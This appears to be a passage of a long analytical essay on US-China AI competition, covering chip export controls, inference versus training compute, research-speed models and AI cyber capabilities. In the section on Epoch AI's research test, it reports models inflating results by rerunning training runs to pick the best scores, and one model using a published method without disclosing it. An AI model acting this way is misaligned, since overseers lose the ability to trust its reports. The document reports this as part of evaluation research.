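Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies don't publish the figure. The estimates of Chinese hosted and accessible capacity in the previous section imply 1 to 1.5 million, near the bottom of that range.

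By early November Nvidia was itself restricting overseas GPU rentals to Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers at Nvidia's cloud partners, while black-market prices for a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million. Those prices and the later fall in B300 rents that Stan reported are what one would expect if chips were becoming scarce in China and easier to get elsewhere.

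The government's own restriction took effect on 19 November. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Sites that share work over a network count as one.

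The main rules in force are:

| Export | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China | BIS decides case by case |
| More powerful chips to China | BIS normally refuses |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Exporters need a licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Chips for data centres that rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies | Exporters need a licence; existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
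| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Exporters need a licence, except for qualifying American-owned users |

None of the November changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January policy on H200s, so sales could resume if Nvidia and both governments wanted them to. The restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad predates the November rule. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May guidance that this restriction applied wherever those companies were located.

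The new rental threshold counts only processing power, as did the rules that allowed the H20. A data centre would reach it with 760 H100s or with about 5,000 chips that have the H20's specifications, and the 5,000 chips would have about eight times as much total memory bandwidth. The rule could therefore allow several times as many instances in a data centre built for inference as in one built for training, if Nvidia or another company made such chips for the purpose. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

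The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. The removed parts included an export category for the weights of advanced AI models. As a result, American export rules now mostly limit computing capacity and only occasionally limit model quality, as when the government suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June.

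## Can more computing make up for a weaker model?

Using more computing on each task, which developers call inference scaling, can partly make up for a weaker model, mainly on tasks where the answer is easy to check. By most estimates, a model trained with a tenth as much computing as its rival needs 10 to 30 times as much inference to match it, and beyond some point more inference stops helping.

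### Ways of spending more on one task

The simplest way to make up for a weaker model with more computing is to let it write more before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, so it can notice a mistake and try something else. Developers teach it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and a program adjusts its parameters to make the successful approaches more likely. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better when given the same number of tokens, and most of its improvement came from using about 30 times as many.

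A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and use a checker to pick the best answer. The checker may be a program, a person or another model. In an example from *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026), a model has to write code to find out whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Its code compares only neighbouring numbers. It passes three tests but fails on the list 1, 5, 1.2, so the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

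The third way is to use a team of agents. One instance splits a job into parts, other instances work on them at the same time, and the first puts the results together. The gain in speed depends on how much of the job has to happen in order:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share done in order + share done in parallel ÷ number of agents)

If a fifth of the work has to be done in order, ten agents finish 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast. Coordination can also fail. Willison (2026) quotes Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that it managed large numbers of agents well on long tasks. But two hours into building a video game level, the model stopped to ask Browne which of two obscure file names one of its agents should use.

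### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. With 100 tries it almost always succeeds at least once.

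The 64 per cent figure assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. Usually a 5 per cent average hides a mixture of problems the model can often solve and problems it can hardly ever solve, and extra tries do little for the hard ones:

| How the 5 per cent average arises | Solved within 20 tries |
|---|---|
| The model has a 5% chance on every problem | 64% |
| It has a 10% chance on half the problems and none on the rest | 44% |
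| It always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others | 5% |

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using the average success rate in the formula never gives an answer below the true one. The error can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one try each and 56 per cent with 250. If every fault had been equally hard, it would have needed only about five tries to reach 56 per cent. Even so, with 250 tries it fixed more faults than the best system at the time, which fixed 43 per cent in a single try.

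Counting a problem as solved when any one of 250 answers is right also assumes that someone can identify the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten. In 100 attempts, a model with a 5 per cent success rate produces, on average, 5 right answers that pass and 9.5 wrong ones that pass. If the developer uses the first answer that passes, 20 tries produce a right answer only 33 per cent of the time and a wrong one 63 per cent of the time. Even with unlimited tries, the developer would get a right answer only 34 per cent of the time. If a stronger model is right half the time, 91 per cent of its answers that pass the same checker are right. A country relying on many copies of a weak model therefore needs better checkers than a country with a strong model.

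A country with many problems to solve can solve more of them with the same number of attempts if its model moves on after each failure. Meir and colleagues found that if a model keeps trying one problem until it succeeds, hard problems use up most of the attempts. For many models, a hundred times as many attempts would then solve far fewer than a hundred times as many problems. If the model tries each problem once, drops the ones it has solved and goes round again, the number solved grows in proportion to the attempts as long as there are plenty of fresh problems. This method suits a search for security flaws across a million programs, but it doesn't help a country that needs to solve one particular problem.

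### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made the first careful measurement of how computing in training trades off against computing during play. Jones trained about 200 small models to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The models used AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Jones varied the computing in training and the size of the search during play, and found that a model trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. Jones had expected that gaining strength during play would take much less computing than gaining it through training. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position,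 while training has to improve the model's play in all of them.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson reviewed several techniques for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in training or inference, at the price of a somewhat larger increase in the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), also written by Ord, turns such findings into a formula, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

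effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth a 25-fold increase in pre-training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested how far extra computing when a model runs can make up for less computing in training. The test used language models that others had already trained and evaluated. The best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4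 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25.

The difference in computing is probably smaller still, because weaker models tend to need less computing per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computing to train as gpt-oss-20b but activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. At that ratio, 14 times as many tokens from the weaker model would take about ten times as much computing. The comparison also mixes models from different dates, so better training methods may account for part of the gap.

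These estimates show roughly what the American lead of about nine to one in computing would be worth if the United States used all of it to run each task for longer:

| Estimate | Inference that replaces ten times the training | Training that nine times the inference replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 6.5 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, several techniques | 10–100 times | 3–9 times |
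| Forethought, rule of thumb | 27 times | 4.7 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 4.8 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 14 times | 6.7 times |

From 2020 to 2024, the computing used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year, so most of the figures in the last column equal about a year of that growth. Better methods and data also improve models, so that much extra computing would make up for less than a year of overall progress. Still, if American developers slowed down and the best Chinese models moved a few months ahead, the United States could probably close the gap on suitable tasks with extra computing, but it could then do only about as many tasks as China.

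Reinforcement learning seems to need a much larger increase in computing than pre-training does to match the same increase in inference. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching a threefold increase in inference takes ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning, and matching a hundredfold increase takes 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000 figure because it depends on slopes read from a few points and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning far more efficient.

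### Why returns flatten

Scores usually rise with the logarithm of inference. Ord found that a hundredfold increase often takes a model from about 20 to 80 per cent on a benchmark. This was true of OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on competition mathematics, and of several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Between those two scores:

score ≈ 20 + 30 × log10(inference ÷ starting amount)

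If scoring 20 per cent on a test costs $1,000, scoring 50 per cent would therefore cost $10,000, and scoring 80 per cent would cost $100,000. Each doubling of spending adds nine points. The first doubling costs another $1,000, but those near the end cost tens of thousands.

Each tenfold increase in attempts often solves about the same number of new problems, because problems vary widely in difficulty. A model that makes k attempts at each problem will solve most of those where its chance of success per attempt is well above 1 in k, and few of those where it is well below. Suppose the model has a chance between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on some of the problems, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 on an equal number. Going from 10 attempts to 100 then solves about as many new problems as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as many additional attempts.

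A weak model can't reach every score a strong one can, however many chips its owner has, because scores eventually stop rising as a model uses more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla compared models by half-year of release and found a plateau in every period, though newer models usually kept improving for longer and scored higher with the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise estimates that training and inference computing can be usefully traded for each other only within a few orders of magnitude.

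### Tasks with no cheap check

*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested extra thinking on translation, where answers are hard to check quickly. The researchers ran models on about 18,000 sentence pairs and rated the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. In the clearest comparison, extra reasoning tokens lowered the score by just over one point. The best result, 82.5, came from a model that used reasoning in both training and inference, but training with reasoning improved scores only slightly and cost more.

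A model can also act as the checker. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, found that generating more candidate answers works better than more training when the checker is good and the task is easy enough, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models fits this result. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, while on an easier test of customer service the smaller model gained more. Extra inference therefore seems to help a weaker model least on the hardest work.

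Some work has to be right every time. A bank, for example, can't send a payment eight times and keep the best result. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, runs each of its 25 tasks eight times and reports how often a model succeeds on every run. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success on each run gets all eight right only 43 per cent of the time. Running more copies lets the bank handle more payments but doesn't make any of them safer, unless the bank can catch mistakes before the money moves.

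### Ord's argument about running costs

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, worked out what would happen if most future gains came from inference at deployment, the computing used to run a finished model. If a new model gets its ability by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Using the middle instance counts given earlier, the United States could do as many tasks with such a model as 840,000 ordinary instances, instead of 84 million, and China as many as 80,000 to 120,000. The United States would keep the same proportional lead, but neither country could use the new ability across its whole economy.

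The first systems that can do a job as well as a person might then cost more to run than the person's wages. If they were cheap, their owner could immediately make large profits and spend them on chips to run more. High running costs would slow this growth, and Ord thinks they could give researchers and governments time to study such systems before they have large effects.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's tests, which measure tasks by how long they take people, to see whether agents were already becoming expensive. xAI's Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per hour of human work at its cheapest, but $13 near the limit of its ability. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

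Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A fuller analysis on the same blog, using METR's data, found that successful runs near a model's limit cost about 3 per cent as much as a person. Ord had divided the largest budget a model could use on a task by the length of a task it could complete half the time. That budget has to cover the most expensive successes, which are often on much longer tasks, so his method overstates the cost of typical work. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29. The 3 per cent figure leaves out failed runs, but adding many of them would still keep the total below the cost of a person. Ord's warning applies better to models working near the limit of their ability than to ordinary work.

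Ord also argued that inference at deployment makes stolen weights less valuable. A thief doesn't have to train the model but still needs computing power for every task. If China stole a model that needed 100 times as much inference, it would match the best American model immediately but could do only about a ninth as many tasks with it. An open-weight model with the same inference needs would be less useful to its users for the same reason. The exception is a thief with only a few important tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling increases this danger because it lets more models reach the necessary ability. It also weakens rules that identify dangerous models by how much computing went into training them.

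The cost of a given ability falls quickly after it first appears. Epoch AI estimates that it drops five- to tenfold a year as developers build smaller models, write more efficient software and buy better chips. At that pace, a model that was 100 times too expensive for wide use would become affordable in two to three years. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a 73-fold drop a year, but other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold to 32,000-fold. The real fall may be slower than these estimates, since distilled models do worse outside benchmarks. High running costs would therefore delay the wide use of a new ability, probably by a year or more, and a country that depended on copying might wait even longer for the model itself.

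### Spending inference during training

Ord's conclusions change if developers use the extra inference to train better models. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It started with an untrained model and added a search that ran the model thousands of times per move, which made it play much better. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves it had chosen with the search. The model could then play better without searching, and adding the search again made it better still.

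The program repeated this cycle over 40 days and 29 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it ended with a rating of 5,185, against that version's 3,739. Without search, the final model still played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055. Most of the computing went into training, so anyone with the finished model could get professional play with very little more.

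If the same process worked for language models, a country could turn inference capacity into model quality. The finished model would need little computing to run, its owner could deploy it in large numbers from the first day, and its weights would be worth stealing. Outsiders might know less about the best models, because developers could improve them inside the company for months. A less ambitious version uses a slow model that needs more computing to write mathematical proofs and computer programs, checks them automatically, and adds those that pass to the training data of the next model.

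Ord thought the full cycle might not work for language models and had seen no laboratory succeed with it. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were getting smaller for the amount of training they received and much cheaper to run. Both trends would make the cycle easier, but we can't tell from public data whether anyone is using it. The less ambitious version is much more certain, since developers already use inference to generate training data. A large stock of inference chips therefore helps a country improve its models as well as run more instances, and a count of instances doesn't measure the first advantage.

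### Better models need fewer tokens

A better model also increases capacity, because it uses fewer tokens to do the same work:

tasks per day = tokens per day ÷ tokens per task

Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, released four months later, to get the same scores on tests of programming and science. Epoch AI found a larger drop in token use on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

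If the cost of a given level of AI ability falls five- to tenfold a year, a country whose models are six months ahead can do the same work at a third to a half of the cost. With nine times as many chips, it could complete about 20 to 28 times as many tasks as its rival. This is probably an upper limit for the United States, since part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and better software, which don't depend on having the best model.

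Chinese developers have worked hard to make models cheap to run, as the low cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro in AISI's hacking tests showed. On tasks that both can do, a cheap model may well complete more per chip than a stronger one.

A developer with few chips for inference can choose to build a model that needs less computing to run. Roberts and colleagues used more than 100 models, including some small ones of their own, to calculate how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between training and repeated attempts at a problem. The usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. They found that a developer who plans to run a model many times on each problem should make it much smaller and train it on far more text, because each attempt then uses less computing. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the best balance for a frontier model could be quite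 different.

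## Does faster AI research come from better models or from more of them?

A country can use its AI to serve customers, run hospitals or plan military operations, but AI research is the one use that also improves all the others. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, a country's lead will grow over time. People who rank countries by model quality expect the better model to help build its successor sooner. People who rank them by computing capacity expect the country with more chips to run more AI researchers and experiments, and so to produce the better model in the end. Rough calculations suggest that the two leads would speed up research by similar amounts. With 3.5 times as many chips, research would be almost twice as fast, and with models six months ahead, it might be up to 1.7 times as fast.

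### How much speed extra effort buys

The usual formula is:

research speed = N^λ

N is the ratio of one side's parallel effort to the other's, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, ten times the effort would make research ten times as fast. In practice it is lower, because parallel teams duplicate each other's work and wait on the same bottlenecks, such as a big training run. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to double its speed and 100 times the effort to go ten times as fast.

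Parrack estimated in October 2026 that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. Those two numbers imply a value for λ:

λ = log 1.9 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 0.51

At that rate, the Chinese laboratory would need a year to make the progress the American one makes in 6.3 months, so it would fall another 5.7 months behind every year. But the actual lag has risen and fallen since 2024 without a clear trend. Either the formula overstates the American advantage, or Chinese laboratories are getting help from somewhere else.

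The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, contains a similar estimate. Its forecasters modelled a laboratory that gets 1,000 times as many researchers, all AIs as good as the best humans, but no more chips. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, which implies a λ of 0.47. They concluded that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much human talent as the United States, but by the same formula, that would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which could cancel out most or all of Parrack's chip advantage. Their stronger arguments are that research secrets leak quickly between companies and that American laboratories recruit from the whole world.

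The two estimates of λ are close, but they measure different things. The AI Futures Project added researchers and held computing fixed, while Parrack compared laboratories with different amounts of computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that keeps the two apart and treats them as equally important:

research speed = labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5

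In this model, quadrupling either labour or computing doubles the speed of research, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. The model gives Parrack's figure of 1.9 if the two laboratories have equal labour and differ only in computing. That assumption is reasonable while people do most of the thinking. Once AI instances do it, the same chips supply both the labour and the experiments, so a 3.5-fold advantage in chips could make research up to 3.5 times as fast, minus any loss from duplicated work. A lead in chips therefore probably becomes more valuable as models improve.

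### What if China pooled its chips?

Parrack's first objection to his own argument is that China could pool its laboratories' computing while the United States could not. Five Chinese laboratories with 130,000 B300-equivalents each would have 650,000 in total. An American laboratory with 1.8 million, somewhat more than the average for the top five, would have 2.8 times as much and do research about 1.7 times as fast. The table shows how this speed advantage changes with λ and with which laboratories are compared.

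| Match-up | American advantage in chips | Speed if λ = 0.3 | Speed if λ = 0.51 | Speed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average top American laboratory against average top Chinese one | 10.5 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Leading laboratory in each country, Parrack | 3.5 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| American laboratory with 1.8 million against five pooled Chinese ones | 2.8 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
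| Average top American laboratory against five pooled Chinese ones | 2.1 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Average top American laboratory against every chip Chinese firms can use | About equal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A Chinese project that pooled five laboratories would be about 2.3 times as fast as any one of them, but still slower than a single well-supplied American company. Matching that company would take nearly all the chips Chinese firms can access.

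The AI Futures Project reached a similar answer from different numbers. It assumed that China would put 10 per cent of the world's AI computing, out of the 15 per cent it had, into one national project, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 per cent. The American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as the Chinese project and do research about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The forecasters called this a conservative case because it assumed that China would centralise almost everything and the United States almost nothing.

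These figures also assume that a merged project would use its chips as well as five separate projects would. Merging would keep rivals from repeating each other's experiments. But it would also lose the benefit of five teams trying different approaches, and a badly run project could waste a good deal of computing on the wrong approach. If the United States also pooled its top five laboratories, the advantage in chips would return to 10.5 times.

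### Why copies of a weak researcher add little

Extra researchers are useful only if their ideas are worth testing. Suppose testing one idea takes 100 chip-hours and a laboratory has 100,000 chip-hours, enough to test 1,000 ideas. If one in 20 of its model's ideas works, the laboratory finds 50 improvements, but with a weaker model whose ideas work one time in 1,000, it finds only one. Running more copies of the weaker model produces more ideas but doesn't add chip-hours to test them, so below some level of skill, extra instances only add to the number of untested ideas.

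This matters because most of the computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend more on experiments than on anything else, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, spend far more on them than on their final training runs.

By the previous section's estimate, a model six months ahead can do the same work for a third to a half of the cost, so each chip does two to three times as much research labour. In Cotra's model, that makes research 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. This speedup is an upper limit for ordinary tasks, and it assumes that AIs do all the labour. The better model's advantage has no such limit for ideas that the weaker model would never have.

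In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether leading models could do a whole research project alone (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*; summarised under the same title in Owen and Bye 2026). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after pre-training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

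GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol reached 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come mostly from older techniques.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies randomly by about a point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will score almost two points above the average. A thousand copies working this way would produce a thousand plausible reports that people would have to check. So the shortage of good checkers that limits repeated attempts also applies to research.

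Newer models fell short of the original result even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial version of the published one, though it didn't say so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that the models are still limited by how well they carry out ideas, not just by how well they come up with them.

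The test covered only one research problem, and the researchers didn't vary the number of agents or chips. It is good evidence that these models lacked the skill to do this project alone, but it can't show how much additional computing would have helped. Later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, may do better. Owen and Bye noted that the results would have been far worse a year earlier.

### Is AI already speeding up research?

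A model that can't run a project alone may still make human researchers much faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't check that explanation because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

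Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and more training computing. If computing grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Labour is only half of what produces better methods, so it has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. The increase has to keep growing because the easy discoveries are made first. Cotra put the required increase at around ten times by now, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

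Cotra stressed that a researcher who works ten times as fast is worth much more than ten researchers. If meetings and duplicated work mean that ten people get only as much done as five working perfectly together, they would make progress 2.2 times as fast, while one person working ten times as fast would make it 3.2 times as fast. She doubted that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. The same reasoning favours a country that runs fewer, faster instances of its best model for research, but counting instances would make that country look weaker.

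*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, suggests another explanation, that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index may have sped up in late 2025 simply because large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused the change. Anthropic's later jump was similar, so each company has sped up once, by about the same amount.

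This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, but future progress could distinguish them. A single new technique would give Anthropic one jump followed by steady progress, while AI that keeps improving AI research should make progress speed up again. If progress does speed up again, the advantage will go to the companies with the best internal models, including models they never release.

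### The pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of each of its models. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to compare themselves on this measure and use it to set shared safety standards, even though publishing it would help competitors.

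The pretraining loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own software. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent a year.

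One possible cause is that AI has begun to find better training methods. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of such discoveries as early as 2027. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, thinks ordinary causes could explain the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, brought together two years of research. OpenAI could then have used chips it already had to train a few larger models in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time, since a very large training run usually takes three or four months.

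If gw is right, the sudden fall is evidence that chips and human ideas mattered, not better AI researchers. If AI did cause it, OpenAI still needed the chips to test what the AI proposed. Either way, OpenAI had a great deal of both chips and AI, so its record can't separate their effects.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. At the usual gain of 14 points a year, that difference is about 19 months of progress.

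The sevenfold acceleration may be real and still overstate how much faster the models are getting better at useful work. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, METR noted on 5 December that Epoch AI's index shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

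### Anthropic's argument that chips come first

Anthropic's May paper, *2028*, argues that a country's supply of chips both creates and maintains its lead in model quality. In its account, more computing trains better models. Better methods multiply what a developer gets from its chips, but finding those methods takes experiments, which also need chips. As models do more of the research, the country with more computing finds improvements faster still. On this view, Chinese developers can't make up for a shortage of chips with cleverness.

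Anthropic describes two ways the contest could look in 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the second, the United States has left those routes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI across its economy and armed forces faster than America does. Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world.

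The formula fits the first scenario surprisingly well. If China lost all outside help and fell 5.7 months further behind each year, its six-month lag in late 2026 would grow to about 12 months by the end of 2027 and 17 by the end of 2028. But there are good reasons to doubt that the lead depends so heavily on chips.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took about ten times as many. If that is right, DeepSeek matched o1 within months using a tenth of the training computation. Epoch AI still agrees with Anthropic's main point, because reasoning models, modern language models and their scaling laws all came from companies with plenty of computing power.

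American companies with more chips don't always have better models. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using perhaps half as many chips as Google DeepMind and fewer than OpenAI, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new high on Epoch AI's index. Having twice as many chips would make research only about 1.4 times as fast, and a rival could easily make up that difference with better decisions, but a tenfold advantage is much harder to overcome.

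Better models also lead to more computing power, because a company with the best model wins more customers and spends the revenue on chips. Anthropic's paper lists American revenue and investment among the reasons that Chinese developers can't keep up. Part of the American lead in computing may therefore be a result of better models as well as a cause of them.

The November rule on foreign rentals and the tighter defences against distillation now make it possible to test Anthropic's argument. If both measures work and the lag is still six months or less at the end of 2027, the argument would be very hard to defend. The same would be true if a Chinese laboratory using only domestic chips repeatedly introduced methods that American companies had to copy. If the lag grows by about half a year each year, the argument will look much stronger.

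The danger is that a small Chinese lag could always be blamed on some route to American technology that stayed open. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America. The American sources it lists are smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers returning home, practice environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. The last source matters most for the question of quality against quantity, because a Chinese laboratory that can use Claude for its research shares part of the American lead in quality. It can't share the American lead in chips in the same way, and American companies can keep their best models for themselves.

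## Which counts for more in cyber operations and war?

Model quality matters most when a target is hard to break into, and the number of instances matters most when there are many systems to attack or defend. Tests of AI hacking in 2026 give fairly good evidence for this. There is almost no public evidence about war, where the answer also depends on drones, sensors and ammunition.

### The case for the better model

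A zero-day is a flaw in software that its makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. If only one country's model can find a certain kind of zero-day, that country can use the flaws to break into rivals' systems, or get its own systems fixed before anyone attacks them. This advantage lasts until the fixes reach most users or a rival's model catches up. Open-weight models recently took four to seven months to catch up.

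In April, Anthropic gave only a consortium of eleven organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of how it could help attackers, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find zero-days and build working attacks on them in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating.

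The clearest evidence for quality comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but it gave Zero Energy stronger defences and no planted path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the time and cost of a typical success:

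| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
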